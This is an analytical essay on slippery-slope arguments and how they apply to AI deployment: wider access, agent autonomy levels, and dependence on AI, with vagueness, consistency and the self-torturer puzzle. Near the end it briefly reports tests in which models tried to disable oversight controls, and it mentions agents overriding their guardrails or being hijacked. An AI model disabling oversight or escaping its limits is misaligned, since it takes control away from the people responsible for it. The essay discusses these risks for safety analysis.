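# Slippery-slope arguments about AI deployment

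## What a slippery-slope argument claims

A slippery-slope argument is an argument against a step that may be harmless in itself, on the grounds that it will lead, through further steps, to something unacceptable. It is also called the thin end of the wedge or the camel's nose in the tent. People use it in many debates over new permissions or restrictions, including those about voluntary euthanasia, gun registration, limits on speech, and genetic engineering. In disputes about artificial intelligence (AI), people use it against both releasing and regulating AI systems.

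In a slippery-slope argument, someone proposes a first step, A. An opponent points to a later outcome, the endpoint B, that both of them reject, and describes a mechanism by which A would help bring it about. The opponent concludes that they should refuse A. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law-review article on how such arguments work, require only that accepting A make B more likely, even if B remains improbable.

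McGraw Hill's *tips on applications*, a study page on fallacies, gives the everyday example of a sleepy parent. The parent reasons that getting up at 3:30 to feed the baby will make her more likely to cry at 3:30 the next night, or even at 3:00, and that she will take longer to fall asleep again. Here A is one feeding, B is a run of broken nights, and the mechanism is that the baby learns that crying brings food. The parent also believes that preventing a bad habit is easier than breaking one. Both beliefs are fairly plausible, even if the parent exaggerates the danger. A whole society is much harder to predict than an infant, so a similar argument about doctor-assisted suicide needs far more evidence.

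The parent's argument depends on the belief about habits more than it seems to. Without that belief, the obvious reply is that the parent can feed the baby tonight and refuse tomorrow. Rizzo and Whitman call this the automaton objection, because a slope argument seems to treat future decision-makers as machines that cannot help doing the wrong thing. Anyone who warns of a slope has to explain why people who take A will not simply stop before B. In *Living on a Slippery Slope* (2005), the philosopher Hugh LaFollette sorts the usual explanations by the cause they give, which may be human psychology, political institutions, the categories people think with, or the kind of laws they have.

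### Slopes and ordinary bad consequences

Most warnings about consequences are not slippery-slope arguments. *The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) illustrates the difference with two objections to legalising cannabis. One is that more people would smoke and more would suffer respiratory disease. The other is that attitudes to harder drugs would soften, and cocaine, for example, might one day be legalised too. The respiratory disease would be a harm caused by the cannabis law itself, which a legislator can weigh against the law's benefits. The cocaine objection would still apply even if the cannabis law itself did only good, because the harm would come from a later decision.

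People easily mistake other arguments from bad consequences for slippery-slope arguments. Walton (2015) observes in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* that students who have just learned the term tend to apply it to any such argument, and that the label alone can put the other side on the defensive.

Scholars also disagree about what B must be. Corner and colleagues hold that the person making the argument must fear that people will re-evaluate B and come to accept what they now find unacceptable. The sleepy parent's argument fails this test, because parents don't come to find broken nights acceptable. Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, is stricter. He regards the claim that Alice will become addicted to heroin because she smokes cannabis as an ordinary causal claim, like saying that water will boil because someone is heating it. For him, a slippery-slope argument must claim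 that heroin becomes acceptable because cannabis is acceptable.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope broadly, as any situation in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. The link can be logical or psychological, and it can run through many short steps or one sharp change, because these differences don't matter to someone deciding whether to support A.

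Hinton's definition distinguishes slippery-slope arguments from forecasts in general, which is useful to a theorist of argument, but it leaves out much of what people worry about. Anneli Jefferson points out in her overview *Slippery Slope Arguments* (2014) that such arguments more often warn that people with other values will get their way than that our own values will decay. The broad definition also suits AI better, because several of the feared endpoints are conditions that nobody would approve of. It is still worth requiring that the steps be actions and not merely events. Hinton quotes the philosopher Wibren van der Burg, who objects on this ground to counting a polluted river, which kills wildlife and then endangers people, as a slope.

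### Three things one sentence can mean

A logical slope is the claim that accepting A commits a person, by reason or consistency, to accepting B. In one version, described by Hinton, accepting A means giving up a principle without which one has no defence against B. A causal slope is the claim that doing A raises the chance that B will happen. A psychological slope is a causal slope that works by changing what people notice, expect or find acceptable.

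Writers have mixed claims about what consistency requires with predictions about what people will do for as long as they have described slippery-slope arguments. The earliest account Walton knows of is by the logician Alfred Sidgwick, who wrote in 1910 of the thin edge of the wedge. Sidgwick said we would be "logically bound" to do something absurd, which is a claim about consistency, and also "led on, step by step" into it, which is a prediction.

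Take a manager who says, "If we let the AI assistant send routine emails without asking, we will end up letting it sign contracts."

She may mean that the firm's reason for the first step is just as good a reason for the last. If the assistant may send emails because it seldom makes mistakes and checking wastes staff time, then it may sign contracts for the same reason, and no one can consistently accept the reason in one case and reject it in the other. On this reading, her argument does not depend on whether anyone ever proposes to let the assistant sign anything. A colleague who disagrees has to name a relevant difference, for example that the firm can correct an email by sending another but is bound by a contract once it is signed.

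She may instead be making a prediction about the firm. Managers will move the people who used to check correspondence to other work. Customers will come to expect an answer within a minute. When contracts start to arrive at the same pace, nobody will have time to read them. This prediction doesn't depend on anyone changing their mind about what an AI system ought to do, and someone disputing it would need facts about staffing and workload.

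Or the manager may be predicting that after months of emails without incident, her colleagues will stop reading the drafts, and a proposal that would have shocked them in January will look like a small extension by December. That prediction needs evidence about attention and habit.

An answer to one of these claims may not answer the others. The difference between an email and a contract answers the logical claim, but the firm may still move from one to the other. Volokh argues that a slope can exist even where a principled distinction is available, because the slope depends on whether other people are likely to draw the line there. Conversely, a survey showing that no firm has ever moved from emails to contracts would not refute the claim that the firm's reasons commit it to doing so.

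In practice, arguments often mix these kinds. Jefferson notes that people commonly predict that A will lead to B because the two will look alike to whoever decides next, or because a chain of small differences, as in the ancient paradox of the heap, will hide the large difference between them. People can make this prediction without thinking the cases are alike, as long as they expect others to think so.

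### Why textbooks and lawyers disagree

The slippery slope is one of the fifteen core textbook fallacies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*. The entry's example is that if you don't go to college, you won't get a degree, without a degree you won't get a good job, and without a good job you won't be able to enjoy life, so you should go to college. The last two steps are weak because plenty of people without degrees have good jobs, and plenty without good jobs enjoy life, yet they are stated as confidently as the first.

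The textbook complaint is therefore mostly about missing evidence. Opponents of doctor-assisted suicide often cite the Netherlands, and according to McGraw Hill's page, once the two sides begin to check what happened there and whether it would carry over to the United States, they are no longer dealing with a slippery-slope argument. That comes close to making such arguments bad by definition, since any that has proper support no longer counts as one. Walton reports, however, that Monroe Beardsley, who classed slippery slopes as fallacies in 1966, allowed in the 1975 edition of his textbook that some are good arguments, and that textbooks now occasionally say the same.

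Legal systems are designed so that one decision shapes the next. A court that decides A creates a precedent, and later courts treat similar cases alike. Rizzo and Whitman give the example of Skokie, Illinois, a village that made it an offence to spread material inciting racial or religious hatred and tried to stop a Nazi group from demonstrating in uniform outside the village hall. A federal appeals court struck the ordinance down. It reasoned that if judges could make an exception to free speech for a demonstration that might inflict psychic trauma on Holocaust survivors, they might also have to allow bans on speech that causes anger, unrest or mere dispute, and nothing would remain of the constitutional protection. This was a prediction about how judges reason, and the court had some evidence about that.

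One law can also make another more likely by making it easier to enforce. For example, if a later government banned guns, the police could use a register of gun owners to decide whose houses to search. Someone who opposes registration for that reason is worried about what other voters and legislators will do, and need not assume that anyone will lose the ability to reason.

Lawyers do not accept every slippery-slope argument. Volokh lists Lincoln, Holmes and Frankfurter among those who saw the argument's limits. If the risk of a slippery slope were enough to reject any first step, it would rule out all government. Any police force, for example, is a possible first step towards a police state, but societies create police forces because they need them.

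### How AI systems reach their users

This kind of AI model consists largely of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the model on data. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Many commercial developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, so that the developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the service.

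Access means who may use a model and in what form. A cautious developer can widen it through staged release, giving the model first to a few outside testers, then to selected customers, then to the public, with time between stages to look for problems. This works only if the developer can stop or reverse the release. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can download, copy and modify the model and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

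An AI agent takes a series of actions itself, such as running code or sending messages, towards a goal someone has given it, whereas a chatbot answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer. An agent's autonomy is how much it may do without a person's approval. A common control is the approval prompt, where the agent pauses, shows the action it is about to take, and waits for the person to allow or refuse it. Some products also let the person approve a class of actions in advance, which stops the prompts for that class.

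A new medicine goes on sale when a regulator licenses it, but AI systems are often deployed without a single decision like that. Suppose that a developer sells a model to a software company, which builds it into a program for scheduling staff. A hospital that already uses the program receives the new feature in a routine update, and a department head switches it on. A nurse who is tired of confirming its changes turns off its requests for confirmation. Later the developer replaces the model with a stronger one, without any decision by the hospital. Each person's choice was defensible, but an AI system now runs the ward's rota without anyone having decided that it should.

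The automaton objection assumes that someone will one day face B and be able to refuse it. With AI deployment, there may be no such person. But the slippery-slope argument requires someone to refuse A on everybody's behalf, and there may be no one who can do that either.

### The three claims about AI

The most serious endpoint in these disputes is loss of control. Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), use the term for hypothetical scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the two types that Bengio and colleagues distinguish. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because competitors do so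 or because they trust the systems strongly. In active loss of control, the systems themselves act to get around human oversight.

Three slippery-slope arguments have endpoints of this sort. The conclusion of each is that people should refuse the first step, and the second premise of each can be read as a logical, causal or psychological claim.

The claim about access concerns who can use a model:

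1. Giving more people access to a capable model is acceptable in itself.
2. Each widening of access leads to the next, up to the release of open weights.
3. It is unacceptable for anyone at all to be able to run a dangerous model that nobody can restrict or recall.

The claim about autonomy starts from the approval prompt. Mitchell and colleagues, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), object to agents that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints, and find a better balance of risk and benefit in agents over which people keep some control. Theirs is an objection to B. It becomes a slope argument when someone adds that the partly autonomous agents will lead to the fully autonomous ones:

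1. Letting an agent take some low-risk actions without approval is acceptable in itself.
2. Each permission leads to a broader one.
3. It is unacceptable for agents to act beyond any limit that people have set or can enforce.

Integration is how far firms, governments and infrastructure depend on AI systems for their ordinary work. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) the claim about it already has the shape of a slope: control slips away through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", until nobody can take the systems out of essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contains a related path, in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work and leaves them unable to meet basic needs, with no single system or event to blame. In premises:

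1. Handing a particular task to an AI system is acceptable in itself.
2. Each task that people hand over leads to further ones and makes it costlier to take any of them back.
3. It is unacceptable for a society to depend on AI systems that it can no longer direct or do without.

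## Vague boundaries and the demand for consistency

Someone who means the second premise of these arguments as a logical claim can defend it by arguing either that each step is too small to matter or that whatever justifies the first step also justifies the last. The autonomy of AI agents is a good test case for both defences, because researchers have published scales that run from almost no autonomy to full autonomy.

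### A thousand small permissions

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents into five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help with parts of it. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides the tasks with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work, and the user can pause it, comment and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over the work. At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password, or is about to do something that requires sign-off. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the agent's logs and press an emergency off-switch but has no other influence.

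These levels are far enough apart that a firm would notice moving from one to the next. A sorites needs much smaller steps. Suppose a firm's agent can take 1,000 kinds of action, which the firm ranks by how much damage a mistake could do, from adding a calendar entry to emptying the company's bank account. At first an employee approves every action. The firm then exempts one kind at a time from approval, starting with calendar entries. The firm's position is the number of kinds it has exempted, so position 1 is the first step, A, and position 1,000, where no action needs approval, is the endpoint, B.

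Jefferson sets out the general form in *Slippery Slope Arguments*. Applied to the firm, it runs:

1. Position 1 is acceptable.
2. If any position in the series is acceptable, so is the next one.
3. Position 1,000 is the last in the series.
4. So position 1,000 is acceptable.

Premise 2, the step premise, is persuasive because it is hard to imagine a manager who accepts 412 exemptions but objects to 413. Applying it to position 1 gives position 2, and 999 applications lead to an agent that can empty the firm's bank account without asking.

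The ancient version of the sorites paradox is about a heap of sand, and its name comes from the Greek word for heap. Taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap, so it seems that you could keep taking grains until only one was left and still have a heap.

An opponent of A runs the argument backwards. Position 1,000 is plainly unacceptable, so by the step premise position 999 is unacceptable too, and so on down to position 1. The firm should therefore not let the agent add calendar entries. But if one exemption more or less never makes a difference, then approving every single action, the arrangement the opponent wanted to keep, is unacceptable as well. Anyone who believes the step premise has to say that all the arrangements are acceptable or that none of them is. The philosopher Jonathan Glover made the same point in 1977 when he said that people who reason this way about cars should either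 ban them or let everyone drive at any speed anywhere. Hardly anybody believes either, so the step premise must be false somewhere.

### Why the step premise is not true

Philosophers who work on vagueness have three main explanations of where it goes wrong.

One view, epistemicism, is that "acceptable" has a sharp boundary and nobody can know where it is. Its best-known defence is Timothy Williamson's book *Vagueness* (1994). Suppose the last acceptable position is 612. Then the step premise has exactly one false instance, "if position 612 is acceptable, so is position 613", and one is enough to break the chain. Nobody can find it, because the boundary depends on countless details of how people use the word. If they had used it very slightly differently, the boundary would have been at 611 or 613 and everyone's judgements would have felt the same, so a person who picks 612 is right only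 by luck. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that ordinary usage could fix a point so exactly.

Supervaluationists hold that usage leaves the boundary open. "Acceptable" can be made precise in many ways that fit everything people already agree on, and a statement is true if it is true on all of them. "Position 5 is acceptable" meets this condition. "Position 600 is acceptable" is true on some and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. But every way of making the word precise puts a last acceptable position somewhere, so the step premise, which denies that there is one, is false on all of them. Oddly, this makes "There is a last acceptable position" true, although no statement of the form "position such-and-such is the last" is true.

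On the third view, truth comes in degrees between 0 and 1. Suppose that "position 1 is acceptable" is true to degree 0.999, "position 2 is acceptable" to degree 0.998, and so on down to 0 at position 1,000. On a common rule, when the second half of an if-then statement is less true than the first, the statement's degree of truth is 1 minus the difference. Each instance of the step premise is then true to degree 0.999, which explains why people believe it. But the argument uses the premise 999 times and can lose 0.001 each time, so the truth of its conclusion can fall to 0. A difficulty for this view is that exact degrees of truth for 1,000 positions seem suspect, as does the exact boundary they replace.

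On the first two views, the conclusion of the sorites version follows from its premises and the fault is in the step premise, although writers on slippery slopes often call the argument invalid. On the third view, the step premise is almost true, and the mistake is to apply it so many times.

Philosophers have not settled which view is right, but nobody needs to settle it to reject the argument about the firm. The view a cautious firm accepts could still affect what it does. If there is a sharp boundary that nobody can see, a firm working close to where it seems to be may already have crossed it, so the firm has reason to keep well back. If the matter is open between positions 500 and 700, a line at 550 fits the meaning of the word as well as one at 650, and the firm can choose whichever is more convenient.

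Jefferson points out that two kinds of action can share a vague boundary and still differ in ways that justify permitting one and forbidding the other. An agent that can add calendar entries and book meeting rooms differs from one that can also move the firm's money, and the firm can explain the difference without knowing exactly where between them the risk becomes unacceptable. At most, the vagueness means that decisions about some cases in between will be somewhat arbitrary.

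### Lines that are arbitrary in place

Speed limits show why a little arbitrariness does not matter much. A limit of 28 or 32 miles an hour might save as many lives as a limit of 30, but no one concludes that there should be no limit. Jones (2011), in *Is there a logical slippery slope from voluntary to non-voluntary euthanasia?*, explains that authorities roughly balance danger against inconvenience and then round the number. Limits are nearly always multiples of five, whether in miles or kilometres, which suggests that the exact number does not reflect a fact about roads. He argues that drawing an arbitrary line is unreasonable only when there is a clear reason to draw it somewhere else.

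A firm might let its agent pay invoices of up to £100, even though an invoice for £101 is hardly riskier. The firm has a reason to set a limit, and a reason to set it nearer £100 than £100,000. It doesn't need a further reason for choosing exactly £100.

Jones does take a practical warning from the sorites, which is that people may never draw a line because no single step forces them to. He suggests deciding on a line in advance, and the Knight Institute essay proposes something similar for agents. An independent body would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work with a given set of tools in a given setting. If the developer gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new setting, the certificate would lapse and the developer would have to apply again. Some of the small steps would then require someone to make a decision.

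The essay's proposed test for assigning levels is less convincing as a safety measure. Evaluators would let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then add more and more help from a user until it reached a chosen success rate, and classify it by how much help it had needed. But the help an agent needs to succeed may be quite different from the supervision it needs to be safe. The choice of success rate, too, would be partly arbitrary.

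Williams (1995), in *Which slopes are slippery?*, distinguishes two kinds of slippery-slope argument. People who make the horrible result argument object to what lies at the bottom of the slope. His example is in vitro fertilisation, which produces spare embryos. The law may permit experiments on them for a limited period, but the objector fears a natural progression to longer and longer periods until scientists are experimenting on developed embryos. People who make the arbitrary result argument object to there being a slope at all, because any line drawn on it would be arbitrary. British law set the limit for embryo research at fourteen days in 1990. Someone would be making this second argument if they complained that an embryo on day fifteen is hardly different from one on day fourteen, and that any limit would face the same complaint, even if they were certain that Parliament would never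 extend the period.

The two objections need different answers. Someone who fears the horrible result wants to know why the limit will hold, so telling them that arbitrary limits are reasonable does not help. Someone who objects to the arbitrary result wants to know why it is fair to treat two nearly identical cases differently. That can be a serious complaint when the cases are people, such as patients who just miss the threshold for a treatment, but it is much weaker against limits on AI agents. A supplier with a £101 invoice waits an extra day for a human signature that a £99 invoice doesn't need, and that seems to be the only injustice. Objections to agent autonomy are nearly always about the horrible result.

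### When the reason for A is also a reason for B

Defenders of the other logical argument, also called the no-principled-distinction argument, claim that whatever justifies A also justifies B, so nobody can consistently accept A for that reason and reject B. The argument does not require small steps from A to B.

Euthanasia is the slippery-slope example that philosophers have examined most carefully. In a 2002 book, the legal scholar John Keown argued that the case for voluntary euthanasia (ending the life of a patient who asks for it) also supports non-voluntary euthanasia (ending the life of a patient who cannot express a wish). He does not claim that it supports involuntary euthanasia, which is killing someone against their will. He observes that under the usual proposals, a doctor would end the life of a patient who asked only after agreeing that the patient would be "better off dead".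 But the doctor could make the same judgement about a patient who cannot ask.

Keown imagines identical twins in hospital with the same painful terminal illness. One is competent and begs for a lethal injection, and the doctor agrees it would be a mercy. The twin then asks the doctor to give the same injection to his brother, who is no longer competent. If death is a benefit, why should the doctor withhold it from the brother?

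Lillehammer (2002), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Logical Slippery Slope Argument*, replies that Keown is either confused about the logic or mistaken about the value of autonomy. A defender of voluntary euthanasia can hold that ending a life is justified only if the patient both requests it and would benefit from it. Similarly, a passenger on an international flight needs both a ticket and a passport, so a passport alone isn't enough. The competent twin has asked for death and his brother has not, so a doctor can consistently treat them differently.

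Jones, who defends Keown, concedes that the doctor need not treat the twins identically, but he thinks a more modest claim survives. He argues that once people accept that doctors can judge a patient to be better off dead, and may act on that judgement, they have accepted non-voluntary euthanasia in principle. His best support comes from the rest of medicine. Doctors offer patients what they judge beneficial, and patients who can decide for themselves accept or refuse it, but when a patient can't decide, the judgement of benefit is normally enough to justify treatment without a request. Jones objects that Lillehammer assumes euthanasia is different without saying why.

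A defender might argue that ending a life is not an ordinary treatment, because only the patient can release the doctor from the duty not to kill, and so a judgement of benefit can never replace the patient's request. Jones would presumably disagree, but the dispute would then be about killing and consent, and logic could not settle it. Keown restated his argument twenty years later in *The Logical Link Between Voluntary and Non-Voluntary Euthanasia* (2022), noting that several prominent scholars of medical law and ethics had rejected or at least not accepted it.

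Even if Keown is right about the link between voluntary and non-voluntary euthanasia, his case against the voluntary kind needs the further premise that the non-voluntary kind is wrong. Glover and Peter Singer accept voluntary euthanasia and also condone the non-voluntary kind. Both sides can agree that the two practices are either both acceptable or both wrong. Jefferson notes that people also use such arguments to support permitting something, as when they say that schools already improve pupils' thinking with better teaching and smaller classes, so there is no good reason to forbid drugs that do it directly. Consistency rules out accepting A but not B when the same reason supports both, but it doesn't help us choose among the remaining combinations.

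Some philosophers think that an argument of this kind defeats itself. Trudy Govier reasons that if A is acceptable and B is not, there must be a relevant difference between them, so the claim that there is none must be false. Jones replies that the argument only needs to assume that A has not yet been agreed to be wrong, not that A is acceptable. It can then show that the case for A would also justify B. If someone establishes that there is no relevant difference and that B is clearly wrong, that is a conclusive reason to reject A. It also means that A's proposer was mistaken to think A harmless in itself.

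A flaw in the reasoning for a first step exists whether or not anyone takes that step. Impact Ethics' *The logical slippery slope is neither slippery nor logical* (2014), a blog post about Keown's argument, uses this point to argue against a logical slope. Legalising physician-assisted suicide, it argues, would not change what a doctor's duty to benefit patients requires for those who can't ask to die. If that duty requires ending their lives, it already does so. Doctors might get used to helping patients die and become readier to think it a duty in other cases, but that would be a psychological slope rather than a logical one.

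### Two papers against full autonomy

The same exchange takes place over software. A bank's fraud filter blocks card payments without human approval. Someone might argue that since people accept this, they have no good reason to insist on approval for an agent that pays invoices. Someone else could take the comparison as a reason to worry about the fraud filter. To make progress, we can ask how the agents that people want to forbid are supposed to differ from the systems they accept, and two papers from 2025 contain detailed answers.

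In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much the AI model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between two branches that a programmer has written. At the third, it chooses which tool to use and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which step to take next and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code, and Mitchell and colleagues say that the system alone is in control only at this level.

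"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" describes autonomy as a "sliding scale" and argues that risks increase as people give up more control. That alone would not support its conclusion, because a steadily rising risk is as much a reason to stop at the third level as at the fourth. A critic could use the sorites paradox to push the cutoff either way. To justify a line at full autonomy, the paper needs to show that something changes at that level.

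One of their two points is that they find no clear benefit in full autonomy to weigh against the harms. This fits poorly with the rest of their analysis, in which they examine how increasing autonomy affects fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. By their own account, agents become more helpful at each level of autonomy, and greater autonomy may lead to solutions that people would not have foreseen. Full autonomy therefore seems to have some benefit, even if the risks outweigh it.

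The better reason is that at the four lower levels developers control the code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can cause security breaches that its developers did not foresee. This difference in kind directly affects whether anyone can enforce a limit, so it would justify a line even if every other risk rose smoothly.

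The exact position of the line is less clear. They object to code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", but the top level of their scale covers any model that creates and executes new code. That includes an agent that writes a short program to draw a chart and runs it in a sandbox, a sealed environment from which it cannot affect anything else. Such an agent doesn't seem to be what the argument is about. The objection depends on the constraints, and the code matters because it may be a way around them.

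Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way to North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and the alarm ended only because people checked one warning system against another. A very simple program could have raised that alarm, so the example supports human checks wherever a mistake would be catastrophic, whatever the system's level of autonomy.

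In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) sort AI systems into three levels. Level 1 systems achieve objectives that people set, level 2 systems also adapt to changes in their environment, and level 3 systems can develop their own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and no one exercises "responsible human oversight" over it. They say they don't object to autonomous AI as such.

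Many of the paper's twelve arguments have little to do with who sets the objectives. Biased data, job losses and users' blind trust are problems with systems at every level. One argument cites the number of reported AI incidents, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose above 600 after February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. That could easily reflect more people using AI and more journalists writing about it. The paper also argues that autonomous weapons at level 2 would be an existential threat without responsible human oversight. If so, the missing oversight makes a system unacceptable, and the level matters less than the paper's definition suggests.

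Like the argument about code, Adewumi and colleagues' case therefore doesn't depend on the levels shading into one another, so a sorites along the scale would not damage it. But "oversight" is also vague, and they deliberately leave it to developers and others to decide what responsible oversight means for each use. On the Knight Institute's scale, an approver who signs off on every payment surely counts as overseeing the agent, but it is unclear whether an observer with an off-switch does. If the observer counts, the agents they want to forbid are rarer than their title implies. If not, they need to say how much more the person must be able to do. A firm could remove one kind of action after another from its approval list and truthfully claim at every point that somebody was still overseeing the agent.

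The three scales also rank the same agents differently. The Knight Institute essay describes an agent that can only use a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision. It has a great deal of autonomy on that essay's definition and very little on the other two. The reverse is true of a coding agent that needs its user's approval to run each program. It reaches the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale because it writes and executes new code. People who agree that agents should not be "fully autonomous" may therefore be agreeing to different rules.

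### Differences that could justify a line

A difference between two steps is relevant only if it bears on the reason for taking the first. The usual reason for letting an agent act alone is that its mistakes cost less than checking would. Suppose an agent gets one action in a thousand wrong, and checking one action costs 50 pence of an employee's time. If a wrong email costs £20 to put right, unchecked emails lose the firm 2 pence each on average, and it should stop checking them. If a wrong contract costs £50,000, unchecked contracts lose it £50 each on average, and it should go on checking them. Both decisions follow from the same principle, so someone who accepts unchecked emails and refuses unchecked contracts is being consistent.

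The stakes matter most in this example, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* likewise recommends level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise and level 4 for work with many small decisions. Reversibility affects the stakes because a mistake usually does less damage if the firm can correct it. Speed affects how many mistakes an agent makes before anyone notices. If an agent repeats a £20 error in 10,000 emails in an hour, the firm loses £200,000, so a sensible firm would limit how many emails the agent can send before someone looks at a sample. In the 1980 false alarm, people still had time to compare one warning system with another, but human approval is a weak safeguard when the person has to give it faster than they can read.

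All three are matters of degree, so a critic can start another sorites on any of them, for example by asking whether a mistake that takes a week to undo is reversible. As with speed limits, the firm can put the line in a somewhat arbitrary place as long as it has a good reason to draw one.

A more serious weakness is that these differences can shrink. If the agent's error rate fell to one in a million, unchecked contracts would lose the firm only 5 pence each, and the principle that justified checking them would now justify stopping. Someone who thinks a person should always sign contracts needs a reason that doesn't depend on the error rate. They might say a contract binds the firm and somebody should have to answer for it. They might also doubt the error rate. Mitchell and colleagues point out that outsiders can hijack an agent with malicious instructions, and a low error rate in ordinary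 work is poor evidence of how the agent will behave when someone is trying to misuse it.

Another difference, whether an agent can change its own limits, does not shrink as agents improve. Mitchell and colleagues worry that an agent may devise a process that overrides its guardrails, and Adewumi and colleagues cite tests in 2024 in which leading models tried to disable oversight controls after the testers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. If an agent can edit its own approval list, the firm's other limits no longer matter much. This difference bears directly on the endpoint of the autonomy argument, which is agents acting beyond any limit that people can enforce. A rule based on it would also differ from either paper's. It would permit an agent that works alone and writes its own code in a properly sealed sandbox, and forbid one that consults its user at every stage but holds the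 administrator's password.

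## Steps that are each worth taking but add up to a loss

A firm can have a good reason for a limit and still exceed it if each further step looks better than stopping. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man thinks clearly at every step and still reaches B. This challenges the automaton objection, which assumes that people who think clearly will stop before B.

### The self-torturer

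*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn 1990) describes a man who agrees to wear a portable device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may try out and compare any settings he likes, after which the dial returns to where it was. He then either leaves it there or advances it by one setting, which earns him $10,000. He can never undo an advance.

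The current rises so little from one setting to the next that he cannot feel the difference, so each week he can move up a setting, collect another $10,000 and feel no worse. But settings that are far apart feel different, and the highest are so painful that he would gladly give back his whole fortune, up to $10 million, to return to 0. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, adds that the pain need not be extreme at any moment for this trade to be plausible, because it will last for the rest of his life.

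The man prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. These circular preferences violate the standard theory of rational choice, under which someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must prefer tea to water.

The sorites about the firm's agent ended in the false conclusion that position 1,000 is acceptable. The self-torturer never believes anything like that. He knows from his trials that setting 1,000 is terrible, but he reaches it by comparing adjacent settings, such as 412 and 413, and taking the one he prefers each time. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) distinguish his repeated decisions about whether a small increase in pain is worth the money from a search for the point where bearable pain ends.

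Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that the puzzle is a sorites after all, but on a different question, whether one more advance is worth $10,000. On his account, the answer is yes at the low settings, no at the high ones, and unclear in between. If so, "every advance is worth taking" is another step premise, plausible for each setting but false for at least one.

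### Whether every step can be a gain

Elson's reply rests on simple arithmetic. If the values of the steps add up, and going from 0 to 1,000 is a loss overall, then at least one of the thousand steps must be a loss, even if the man can't tell which.

Elson illustrates this with invented numbers. Each advance is worth 5 units of money to the man, and the total badness of the pain is about 1.333 raised to the power of the setting. The tenth advance brings 5 units and adds about 4.4 units of pain, so he should take it. The eleventh brings 5 and adds nearly 6, so he should stop at setting 10. Each further step leaves him worse off than the one before, and from setting 16 he is worse off than if he had never worn the device. A real person's values are not this exact. Elson accepts that the best stopping point may be a blurred region, and thinks the man should pick a setting inside it.

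The remaining claim is that neighbouring settings feel the same. In *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy think that Quinn's argument goes wrong. On their proposal, as Tenenbaum and Raffman describe it, the man would try the settings many times in a mixed order and describe each one. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and the next 96 per cent of the time, and otherwise call them "moderately painful". Since he describes 0 and 1,000 quite differently, his descriptions must change between some neighbouring settings, and he should treat that change as evidence of more pain.

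Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that the man need care about this. He may care only about how he feels now, and he feels no difference. They also object that the standard theory has to treat a step the same way whether it is part of a series or on its own. They imagine Barry, who has mild chronic back pain. Researchers make him a one-time offer of $100,000 for a single injection that will worsen the pain too slightly for him to notice. Surely he may accept. But if his pain matches a setting at which the self-torturer should stop, the standard theory seems to imply that he should refuse. The example is awkward for the theory, though perhaps not decisive. Our confidence that Barry may accept may come from the same thought that takes the self-torturer to 1,000, that a harm nobody can notice is no harm.

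Their other example is harder to answer. Suppose each cigarette carries the same tiny chance of causing cancer, however many the smoker has already had, so no cigarette is a worse bet than the first. If the smoker's preferences stay the same, the standard theory allows smoking either every cigarette or none. Yet someone who smokes a few and then quits to limit the total risk seems reasonable.

### Stopping where you planned to

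Quinn argues that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. To find one, he can compare settings far enough apart to feel different. White describes a version of this method by the philosopher Erik Carlson, in which the man considers only settings 0, 50, 100 and so on. If, taking both money and pain into account, he prefers 300 to every lower setting on this list but finds 350 clearly worse than one of them, he plans to stop at 300.

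When he reaches 300, though, he can get another $10,000 for no noticeable increase in pain. Quinn holds that a reasonable plan still binds him if he correctly anticipated all the facts when he made it. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that the man should expect to regret abandoning the plan, because if he doesn't stop where he planned, he has little reason to think he will stop anywhere.

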